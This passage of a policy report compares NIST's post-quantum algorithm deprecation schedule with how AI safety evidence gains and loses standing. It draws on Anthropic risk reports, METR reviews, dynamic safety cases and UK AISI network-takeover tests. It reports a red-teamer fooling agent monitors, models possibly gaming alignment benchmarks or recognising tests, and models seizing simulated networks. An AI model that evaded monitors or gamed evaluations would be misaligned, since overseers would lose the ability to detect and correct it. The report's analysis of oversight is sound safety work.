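Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), requires agencies to move high-value assets and high-impact systems to post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and to post-quantum digital signatures by 31 December 2031. Key establishment is the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. A system is high-impact if a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could cause damage in the government's highest category. The order doesn't cover national security systems.

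Key establishment comes first because adversaries can already record key exchanges to break later.

The order applies to systems, while NIST's statuses apply to algorithms. In early 2031, elliptic-curve key exchange will be deprecated, so NIST's rules would let a data owner decide to keep using it. The order removes that choice for high-impact systems, though their data owners still have it for signatures until the end of 2031.

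The order also gives NIST until 19 December 2026 to speed up its product-testing programme. A proposed purchasing rule, due the same day, would require contractors to meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, quotes NIST's assessment that "these deadlines leave little margin".

Agencies were poorly prepared even for the old timetable. On 6 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 24 of the largest and found that none had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it reviewed. According to EconoTimes, the gaps included cryptographic expertise, system inventories, processes for funding the migration and plans for testing post-quantum products. The missing inventories matter most in an emergency, because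 an agency that doesn't know where it uses P-256 can't replace it quickly, whatever date NIST sets.

### 30 November to 6 December 2026

The week's news concerned two separate discoveries, and much of the alarm came from people who ran them together.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the lattice mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures. Matishak and Martin report that the company said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Johnson (2026) writes in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that using the attack would almost certainly require a quantum computer and a nearly unimaginable amount of computing power.

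On 2 December the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement about discoveries, privately disclosed by AI companies, that affect some cryptography already in use. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in its own notice that day the NSA described a significant threat to systems that guard sensitive information. The news agency Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They may be compatible if the attack is serious but still too expensive for most attackers.

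The NSA also told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency's schedule for those systems already had a deadline of 1 January 2027. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare, endorsed the guidance that day.

NIST followed with a statement late on 3 December. It said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported, apparently the lattice result, and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It asked organisations to accelerate their transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems, and promised a revised, "more aggressive" timeline for deprecating the older algorithms.

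On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government's warning referred to weaknesses they had found, and said these were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

News reports on 6 December added no technical detail. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) confirms that the companies won't publish their methods.

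The lattice result slightly weakens the case for migrating to the new algorithms, while the undisclosed findings strengthen it because they weaken the old ones. Someone who mistook the two for a single discovery might conclude that the new standards were at risk and delay migrating, which is the reverse of what the agencies advised. A hybrid is a reasonable response to both discoveries, since it stays secure if only one half fails. But if the older half is badly broken, the hybrid is no stronger than its post-quantum half.

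### Whether any approval status changed

NIST does not appear to have changed any algorithm's approval status by 6 December. SP 800-131A still dated from 2019, and its tables did not yet include even the October deprecation. RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms with at least 112 bits of strength were still acceptable for signing and key establishment. The October schedule was 37 days old when NIST announced plans to revise it.

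Whether NIST should lower a rating depends on how much work the unpublished attacks take. Suppose one of them applies to P-256, whose estimated strength is 128 bits. If the attack takes about 2<sup>120</sup> operations, P-256 is weaker than estimated but still above the 112-bit minimum that has applied since 2014, and the rating could stand. If it takes 2<sup>100</sup>, P-256 falls below the minimum, and NIST would have to disallow it for new signatures. A cryptographer might call the curve "broken" in either case, because the word usually means only that an attack needs less work than the design was meant to require.

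The definition of "acceptable" still in force requires that no security risk is currently known, and three federal agencies had just announced a risk to some algorithms in use. Under a literal reading, the affected algorithms had already lost that status, although only a small group knew which ones they were.

NIST also can't lower a single rating without tipping off attackers. If it disallowed P-256 and left RSA alone, attackers would know to look for a weakness in P-256. This problem didn't arise with Dual_EC_DRBG, because Shumow and Ferguson had published the weakness six years earlier, and only someone with the secret number could exploit it. Speeding up the timeline for all the older public-key algorithms together would reveal less. That may be one reason NIST referred only to "quantum-vulnerable" standards, though it has not said so.

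From 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop accepting certificate authority keys that use P-256. A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches for websites by signing their certificates. If a site's chain of certificates includes an affected key, visitors will see a full-page warning. According to Johnson, Google gave no reason for singling out P-256.

| Who set the date | What it covers | Date for P-256 |
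|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2019 tables | All federal uses | Acceptable, no end date |
| NIST, draft transition report of November 2024 | All federal uses | Disallowed after 2035 |
| NIST, final transition report of October 2026 | All federal uses | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| White House, June 2026 | High-value and high-impact federal systems | Replaced by the end of 2030 for key establishment, 2031 for signatures |
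| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 2026 | Their own systems | Replaced in the first half of 2027 |
| Google, December 2026 | Certificate authority keys in Chrome | Rejected from 15 March 2027 |

Chrome's date comes almost four years before NIST's deprecation begins and almost nine before its ban. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Google's rule covers only certificate authority keys. Google encourages website operators to replace their own P-256 keys but doesn't require it. Authority keys are also the most dangerous to lose, because a forger who breaks one can issue certificates for any site, while breaking a website's key only lets the forger impersonate that site.

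Still, Chrome's rule is stricter than anything in NIST's tables. A browser checks a certificate by verifying a signature, and NIST normally still allows verification as legacy use after it bans signing. Google can be stricter because certificates, unlike archived contracts, are easy to replace. Google also controls the browser, so its date takes effect when the browser updates.

### What the public was not told

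None of the official statements named an affected algorithm. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, complains that NIST did not say in its short statement whether the problem lay in RSA, P-256 or elsewhere, or whether the attack even needs a quantum computer. The agency also did not link to the statement from its home page or news pages. NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, had therefore told the public less than the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

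People tried to infer what the undisclosed discovery was. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library, studied the NSA's guidance on which algorithms operators should look for and concluded that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

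The inference from the NSA's list is suggestive but weak. Under the guidance, operators should look for algorithms outside the NSA's approved suites, such as DSA, EdDSA and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. But Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm in each family, so an algorithm's absence doesn't mean the agency considers it insecure. Google's choice of P-256 is stronger evidence, though still circumstantial, because P-384 keys would have been just as easy to name.

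Because of the secrecy, agencies can't tell whether a stopgap would protect them. Suppose an agency has an old payment system that can't run post-quantum algorithms before 2029. It could switch to 3,072-bit RSA, which the NSA suggested as a possible stopgap. The agency would be reasonably safe if only 256-bit curves are affected, but the work would be wasted if the findings also apply to RSA, as Cloudflare's Matthew Prince advised people to assume.

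Soghoian also expects panic to do damage, because organisations that rush a large upgrade skip planning and testing, and can take down important systems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their messages.

The case for secrecy is that defenders can't replace these algorithms in days. A description of the attack would reach criminals and foreign governments long before most hospitals and banks had migrated, and even the name of the algorithm would tell other researchers where to search. This is a convincing reason to withhold the methods but a less convincing one to withhold the names, because by 4 December anyone looking for a target could already read about P-256 in Google's announcement and on Schneier's blog. NIST had told ordinary administrators to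 start with high-risk and critical systems, but not which of the older algorithms to replace first. It could have ranked those algorithms by urgency without explaining the ranking.

### A path to speed up, or false precision

The schedule was useful in one respect. When the warning came, NIST had already published replacement standards and settled the order in which systems should move, and the White House had told every agency to name someone to lead the migration. On 2 December the agencies could therefore tell people to do the same things sooner, whereas without the schedule they would have had to tell them to start designing a migration. Anthropic and OpenAI could also bring forward their existing plans.

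But the dates look less reliable than they did in October, and more precise than NIST's evidence justified. NIST based the schedule mainly on the expected progress of quantum computers, how long migrations take and a political target from 2022. None of these has much bearing on whether somebody will find a new attack on the mathematics. Other planners had already chosen different dates. Coker lists milestones between 2028 and 2030 for government systems in Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK, and a 2029 target at Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft.

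Anthropic and OpenAI haven't disclosed when they made their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone at NIST knew of them when the final report came out. If someone did, NIST published dates it had reason to doubt. If nobody did, the government had information that the agency setting the ratings lacked. Either would be a worse fault in the system than a mistaken forecast, because NIST can lower a rating in time only if it learns of discoveries like these and can act on them.

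The evidence so far favours keeping the sequence but relying less on the dates. A company that controls its own software can move years faster than the schedule. Most federal agencies probably can't, given the GAO's findings and the time it takes to certify new products. An earlier date will help them only if they also get money, staff and tested products.

NIST could also have planned for the surprise with a rule for bringing dates forward. Ounsworth's 2024 comment pointed to the lack of one. Such a rule might have required NIST to review every affected rating within 30 days of a credible report of a new attack, and to mark those ratings "under review" in the meantime. Users would then have seen in the tables that the ratings were in doubt, without learning anything about the attack.

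## How AI safety evidence gains and loses standing today

NIST's post-quantum schedule had dates but no rule for bringing them forward when a new attack appeared. AI developers' safety policies do list triggers, such as a much more capable model, that require the company to reassess risks, and some also require reassessment after a set time. But unlike NIST's statuses for algorithms, the policies rarely specify what people may still use the old assessment for until a new one arrives.

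### Anthropic's risk reports

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's released models, and some it uses only internally, as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August 2026 has a coverage date of 15 July, the earliest allowed. The next is due by mid-February 2027, when the information in the August report will be seven months old.

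Anthropic must also analyse a single model early if it releases one it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model it uses only internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the risks significantly exceed those it has already covered. Because the 30 days run from that determination rather than from when staff begin using the model, a slow decision postpones the deadline.

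The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is adequate. It also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

The policy doesn't change the standing of the old report while Anthropic prepares the new one. Anthropic commits either to keep its safeguards as the report describes them or to disclose noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. Someone who reads the August report in December can't tell from it whether a safeguard still works as described.

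Anthropic, like NIST, has moved a deadline. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished a round of tests in 2024 three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushing elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance out of it. This is a fair reason, because a poorly elicited test is weak evidence even when it is new. But models weren't improving any more slowly, so the change also doubled the time a result had to remain valid before the next test.

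A test result can also gain or lose significance without anyone repeating the test, because the threshold it is judged against can change. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research and development (R&D) in April and July 2026. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant.

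### Grades for the risk, not for the evidence

The earliest version of the policy was closer to pass or fail. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version relies more on written arguments with graded conclusions. In the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*, Anthropic rates it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

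Four lines of evidence support that rating. Two indicate that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion is stronger than any one of them. NIST, by contrast, treats a system as no stronger than its weakest part. Drawing a stronger conclusion from the combined evidence is reasonable if the four lines are independent, but less so if one flaw could undermine several of them. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could be such a flaw.

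The ratings can change between reports. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report of the same name, notes that the risk from misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". The post also reports that Anthropic retroactively revised a rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter for harmful material. According to the post, Anthropic was also less confident in its rating for automated R&D, now "low", because models now do so well on its best task-based tests that the tests can't measure further improvement.

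All these grades describe the risk. A "low" looks the same whether it is based on fresh tests or saturated ones, and a reader has to go through 186 pages to find out which.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU code

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) ties assessments mainly to launches. A new frontier model needs one, and so does an existing model if a significant change, such as letting customers fine-tune it, means that the earlier report no longer reasonably applies. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also reserves the option to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. Evidence that was too weak could therefore become sufficient because a competitor released a model.

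The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could help cause severe harm. The company's early-warning tests use a lower alert threshold, chosen so that a model below it shouldn't reach the critical level before the next round of tests. This margin is meant to keep a reassuring result valid until that next round, much as an agency has to choose an algorithm that will stay secure for as long as its data needs protection. If models improve faster than expected, the company can test more often or adjust the threshold. Without a published interval between tests, though, outsiders can't tell when a result is overdue for renewal.

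The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) goes furthest in setting out when safety evidence loses its standing. The code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory sends the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report that justifies accepting the model's risks and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. New tools for the model, a serious incident, or research that casts doubt on the original tests could do that.

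Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip an update if the model's capabilities, its tendencies and what it can access haven't changed. SHA-1 is a reason for caution about that exemption, because it lost most of its collision resistance while its specification stayed the same. The rule that doubts about the tests trigger an update covers the equivalent case in AI, but only if the developer notices the research raising those doubts and accepts that it matters.

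| Policy | What requires a new assessment | Who decides | The old assessment meanwhile | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months passing, a significantly more capable release, or a significantly riskier internal model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Stays published with no expiry date | Dated and triggered, with graded risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, or a change that makes the earlier report inapplicable | Company leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Applies until such a change | Triggered, with two capability levels, High and Critical |
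| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | An alert threshold, the launch of a model at a critical level, or problems found after release | Company governance bodies | Stands unless monitoring shows a need to update it | Triggered, with binary thresholds |
| EU code, July 2025 | Six months passing for the most capable models, or anything that materially undermines the justification | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | Stands until the developer updates it and logs the changes | Dated and triggered |

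None of the four gives an individual test result its own status. A developer can rewrite its overall conclusion and still cite an old test to support it, with no label showing that the test now supports less than it did.

### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching triggers to the individual claims in a safety case. The method comes from self-driving cars, where the safety standard UL 4600 recommends safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits.

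1. The developer writes the safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.
2. It links indicators to the claims they could disprove. For the claim that a monitor catches sabotage, the indicator might be the share of planted sabotage attempts that the monitor catches each month.
3. Software compares new data with the limits, and also checks whether the argument still matches the current version of the system.
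4. When an indicator crosses its limit, the software marks the claim as in doubt, along with the higher claims that depend on it. People then decide whether to rewrite the argument, add safeguards or restrict the model.

The paper demonstrates the idea on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. This approach improves on the company policies because the developer commits to a number in advance. Under Anthropic's policy, staff must judge whether a new model is "significantly" more capable, at a time when the company may be eager to release it.

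A limit works poorly, however, when the measurement is noisy. Suppose a monitor's true catch rate for sabotage attempts is 95 per cent, and the developer sets an alarm for any month in which the measured rate is 90 per cent or lower. The alarm will go off by chance in about one month out of four with 20 planted attempts a month, but only about one month out of 375 with 200. A developer that runs the small test will soon learn to ignore the alarm. For rare, catastrophic events, there may never be enough data for any indicator.

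Choosing the right indicator is harder still. In a June progress report, METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses AI risks, says one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors AI agents. The researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to succeed. That conclusion depends on models having to plan where a monitor can read it. A useful indicator would therefore measure how much a model can plan without writing anything down, because a count of past incidents would not show a change in that ability.

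Training may also teach models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether this has happened. An indicator built on such a benchmark could stay within its limit while the claim it supports became false. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the first version of the argument still has to be correct, especially for the most severe risks, because monitoring can only check the claims that somebody thought to write down.

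### METR's October 2026 review

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

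Their doubt about the methods matters because a finding of "low" risk, even if true, is weak evidence when the method would probably have returned "low" for a high risk too. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high. An assessment method returns "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low, but also 80 per cent of the time when it is high. A result of "low" should then reduce the reader's estimate only to 8.6 per cent. If the method returned "low" in just 10 per cent of high-risk cases, the same result should reduce the estimate to 1.2 per cent.

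A plain "valid" would hide the weakness of the alignment evidence, and "invalid" would suggest that METR thought the risk was high. If the conclusion holds because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it will stop holding when a capable enough model arrives, whatever the date of the next report. Good evidence about a model's aims might have lasted longer. Under Anthropic's own policy, a case may rely heavily on limited capabilities while the risk is merely plausible, but will probably need other support as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

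Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review appeared 97 days after the coverage date, so even the outside check described models from mid-July.

METR has split its verdict this way several times in 2026. The table includes its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data.

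| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view of the conclusion | METR's view of the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low risk | Agreed | Some of the supporting claims were weak |
| May, automated R&D | Very low risk | Agreed | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |
| October, misalignment | Low risk | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
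| November, automated R&D | Low risk | Agreed, for the models of 15 July | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

The May review shows a conclusion gaining support after publication. Anthropic had based this conclusion partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. By May, however, METR had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. In the March review, weeks of public use without a major incident had also raised METR's confidence.

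An algorithm also earns trust when years of attacks fail, but cryptographers publish their attempts. A few weeks of using an AI model without apparent problems is weaker evidence against sabotage, because successful sabotage might go unnoticed. It is better evidence that the model can't automate a whole field of research, because such automation would be hard to miss.

### Proposals for expiry dates, confidence grades and retirement

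Several people have proposed parts of a graded system, but none of the proposals described here combines those parts into dated statuses like NIST's.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proposing a retired status. It sets out criteria for deprecating a benchmark, fully or in part, once it no longer serves its purpose. The paper's use of the word differs from NIST's, since agencies may still use a deprecated algorithm, while people should stop using a fully deprecated benchmark. The proposal would suit Anthropic's saturated R&D tests. But it applies to the test and not to past results, so it doesn't settle what a developer may do with a safety case that already cites results from a deprecated benchmark.

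*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Barrett, Fox and colleagues, is the fullest attempt at confidence grades. It addresses the problem that a safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, such as that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk, which nobody can make with certainty. They tried to put a number on their confidence in an argument that a model lacks hacking skills. This was difficult, but it helped them improve the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models play a panel of experts who revise their judgements over several rounds. That makes the process repeatable, but the models may share blind spots, in which case their agreement would be little evidence that an estimate is right.

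Anthropic has experimented with limiting the scope of its safety evidence by capability instead of by date. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the company's argument that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope. NIST does something similar when it rates a range of key lengths together. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a new sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. This approach saves work on minor updates, but it requires measuring capability well enough to know when a model has left the range. Anthropic concedes that it has become more difficult and more subjective to confidently rule out that a model has reached its R&D threshold.

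METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March. METR prefers periodic assessments of whole companies to one assessment per model at release, which suits risks from models that a company uses internally for months or never releases. Readers can see from the window when the findings were true, but not how long they may rely on them. A fixed expiry date would set that limit, but there is reason to distrust any particular date because, according to Cotra, it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk even a few months ahead.

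## Applying four statuses to AI safety evidence: a worked example

An assessor could give each test result or audit its own status, as NIST does with algorithms. The scheme below is this report's own illustration of how that might work, and no standards body or AI developer uses it.

| Status | What people may do with the evidence |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Use it to support new decisions |
| Deprecated | Use it to support a new decision only if a named person records the risk and accepts it |
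| Legacy use | Use it to explain past decisions, but not to support new ones |
| Disallowed | Not use it to support the stated claim |

Each status applies to one item of evidence used to support one claim. A report that a model failed a hacking test can be acceptable as evidence about that model and disallowed as evidence about its successor, much as SHA-1 has different statuses for different purposes.

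Evidence moves to legacy use if people had good reason to rely on it at the time and something has changed since. If the test was faulty or never covered the claim, the evidence is disallowed, and nobody can use it to justify an earlier decision either.

Suppose a hospital group has a hardened network (one with strong standard defences) but no staff watching it at night. In July 2026, its head of security postpones hiring night staff for a year, partly because of the claim that no public AI model can take over a hardened company network unaided.

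### The UK's simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models' hacking abilities on simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first success, in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimates the attack would take people 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Under the scheme, the result would be disallowed from the first day as evidence about well-defended networks, because the test didn't include one.

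OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) gives AISI's results for the company's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model did better on The Last Ones than Mythos Preview had in April, but it never completed Doing Life, a network with some extra defences, such as antivirus software on every machine.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two newer OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run.

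| Results published | Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| July 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Doing Life | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 10 |
| 1 December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| 1 December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
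| 1 December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The newer model was also faster and cheaper. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive had expected it to "hold for a lot longer".

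The conditions limit what the December result can support. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively began as an attacker with a foothold inside the network. Internet access was off throughout.

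### Defining the claim and dating its failure

The claim behind the hospital's decision is too vague to rate until someone defines its terms. "Public" could mean that anyone can use the model, perhaps for a fee. Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that GPT-5.5 was generally available but Mythos Preview was not, so under this definition the April success doesn't count against a claim about public models. "Can" could refer to the model's ability with safeguards off, which is what AISI measures. "Take over" could include attacks that start from a foothold on an unmonitored network.

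Under these definitions, the December result refutes the claim, but not the narrower claim that ordinary users can't get a public model to do this while its safeguards are on. A hospital could still rely on the narrower claim, but it would need evidence about safeguards instead of ability.

The best evidence for the original claim was the July system card. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities but couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, also found clear limitations against such targets.

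This evidence had weaknesses from the start. The model failed all ten attempts on Doing Life, but it reached step 21 of 23 in three of them. A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would fail ten times in a row about 11 per cent of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>). The card also covers only OpenAI's models, so the hospital would have had to assume that no competitor's public model was better at hacking. A strict assessor might have rated the evidence deprecated immediately, but the calculation below treats it as acceptable from 9 July.

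GPT-6 Astra became public on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). If AISI tested a model with the same abilities as the released one, the claim was false by that day. It may have been false earlier. AISI hasn't yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy, and it notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts.

### Comparing three expiry rules

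The July evidence was 56 days old when the claim failed on 3 September. With a fixed expiry, it would stay acceptable for the rest of the expiry period. A three-month period starting on 9 July lasts 92 days, so the false evidence would stay acceptable for another 36 days. A six-month period lasts 184 days, which leaves 128. Major releases don't come at fixed intervals, so the table gives two versions of a review at every major release.

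| Rule | When the July evidence stops being acceptable | Days after 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month expiry | 9 October 2026 | 36 |
| Six-month expiry | 9 January 2027 | 128 |
| Review at every major release, with the rating suspended on release day | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
| Review at every major release, with the rating unchanged until AISI reports | 1 December 2026 | 89 |

Under the six-month rule, the evidence would have stayed acceptable for another 39 days after AISI publicly refuted the claim. In practice, most assessors would step in before then, but the evidence's status would then change because of a trigger rather than the date.

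The results for the fixed periods also depend on when in the period a claim happens to fail. If it is equally likely to fail at any point, false evidence stays acceptable for an average of about 46 days with a three-month expiry and 92 days with a six-month one. For the evidence to expire by the day this claim failed, the expiry period would have had to be eight weeks or less. Running a test that often may be practical, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November, but building a new test each time an old one becomes too easy is harder.

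An expiry date can also lead assessors to renew evidence by retesting the wrong model. On 9 October an assessor could have repeated the July tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, seen it fail again and restored the evidence to acceptable for another three months. The result would have been accurate, since that model later failed on Zero Energy too, but by then it was no longer the strongest public model. To renew evidence for a claim about all public models, assessors have to test the strongest ones available on the renewal date.

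A review at release avoids that mistake but can still reach the wrong answer. Two days before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated it Critical, the company's highest level of cyber risk. The main evidence came from attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, not on a company network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a sharp increase in hacking ability, but no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets". A reviewer who gave Irregular's finding more weight than OpenAI's rating could have kept the July evidence acceptable until AISI reported, 53 days longer than a simple three-month expiry would have.

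That is why the suspension matters more than the review. If a major release automatically moves the evidence to deprecated, a slow or mistaken reviewer can't leave it at full standing by default. The hospital's head of security could still rely on the evidence during the review, but would have to accept the risk in writing.

Because releases are frequent, evidence could be suspended much of the time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about seven months. If each review took 30 days, these four releases would have kept the evidence deprecated for 120 days, and other companies' releases could have filled most of the rest. People who have to sign for every decision soon stop reading what they sign. The assessor therefore needs to define a "major" release. The definition would have to make clear whether it includes a release like Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch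 AI, a research group, describes as only a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks.

Any such definition will miss some changes. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports AISI's results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, about a month after the first. The newer version did better on The Last Ones and completed a second simulated network that the earlier version had failed. Anthropic hadn't given the model a new name, so a rule based on major releases might not have required a review. A three-month expiry would eventually have forced one. It would also force a review after people find better ways to use an old model, even though nothing new has been released.

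### Using deprecated status as a warning

An assessor can change the status of a claim about public models before a new model is released. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still unreleased. The claim might still have been true, since no public model had changed, but it was unlikely to stay true for long, so deprecated status suits it well. The same pattern had appeared in the spring, when Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones while its developer restricted access to it. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, also completed the network in AISI's tests.

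With that extra trigger, the July evidence would have had this history:

| From | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Acceptable | OpenAI publishes tests of its strongest public model |
| August | Deprecated | OpenAI can't rule out Critical ability in an unreleased model |
| 3 September | Legacy use | OpenAI releases that model, having rated it Critical |

An assessor who wanted to see a model take over an actual test network might have delayed the last step until 1 December, but the evidence would still have lost full standing before 3 September.

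The hospital's decision is still a problem because the head of security made it in July, when the evidence was acceptable, and it runs until July 2027. Legacy-use evidence can explain why the hospital postponed the night staff, but it can't justify postponing them any longer. So when evidence is downgraded, somebody has to reopen the decisions that still depend on it. A rule like NIST's on security life would require the evidence to stay acceptable for as long as the decision runs, but no test could have shown in July what models would be able to do a year later. The hospital could have made the decision easier to reverse, for example by agreeing terms with a monitoring company that could start at short notice.

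### An alignment audit of one model version

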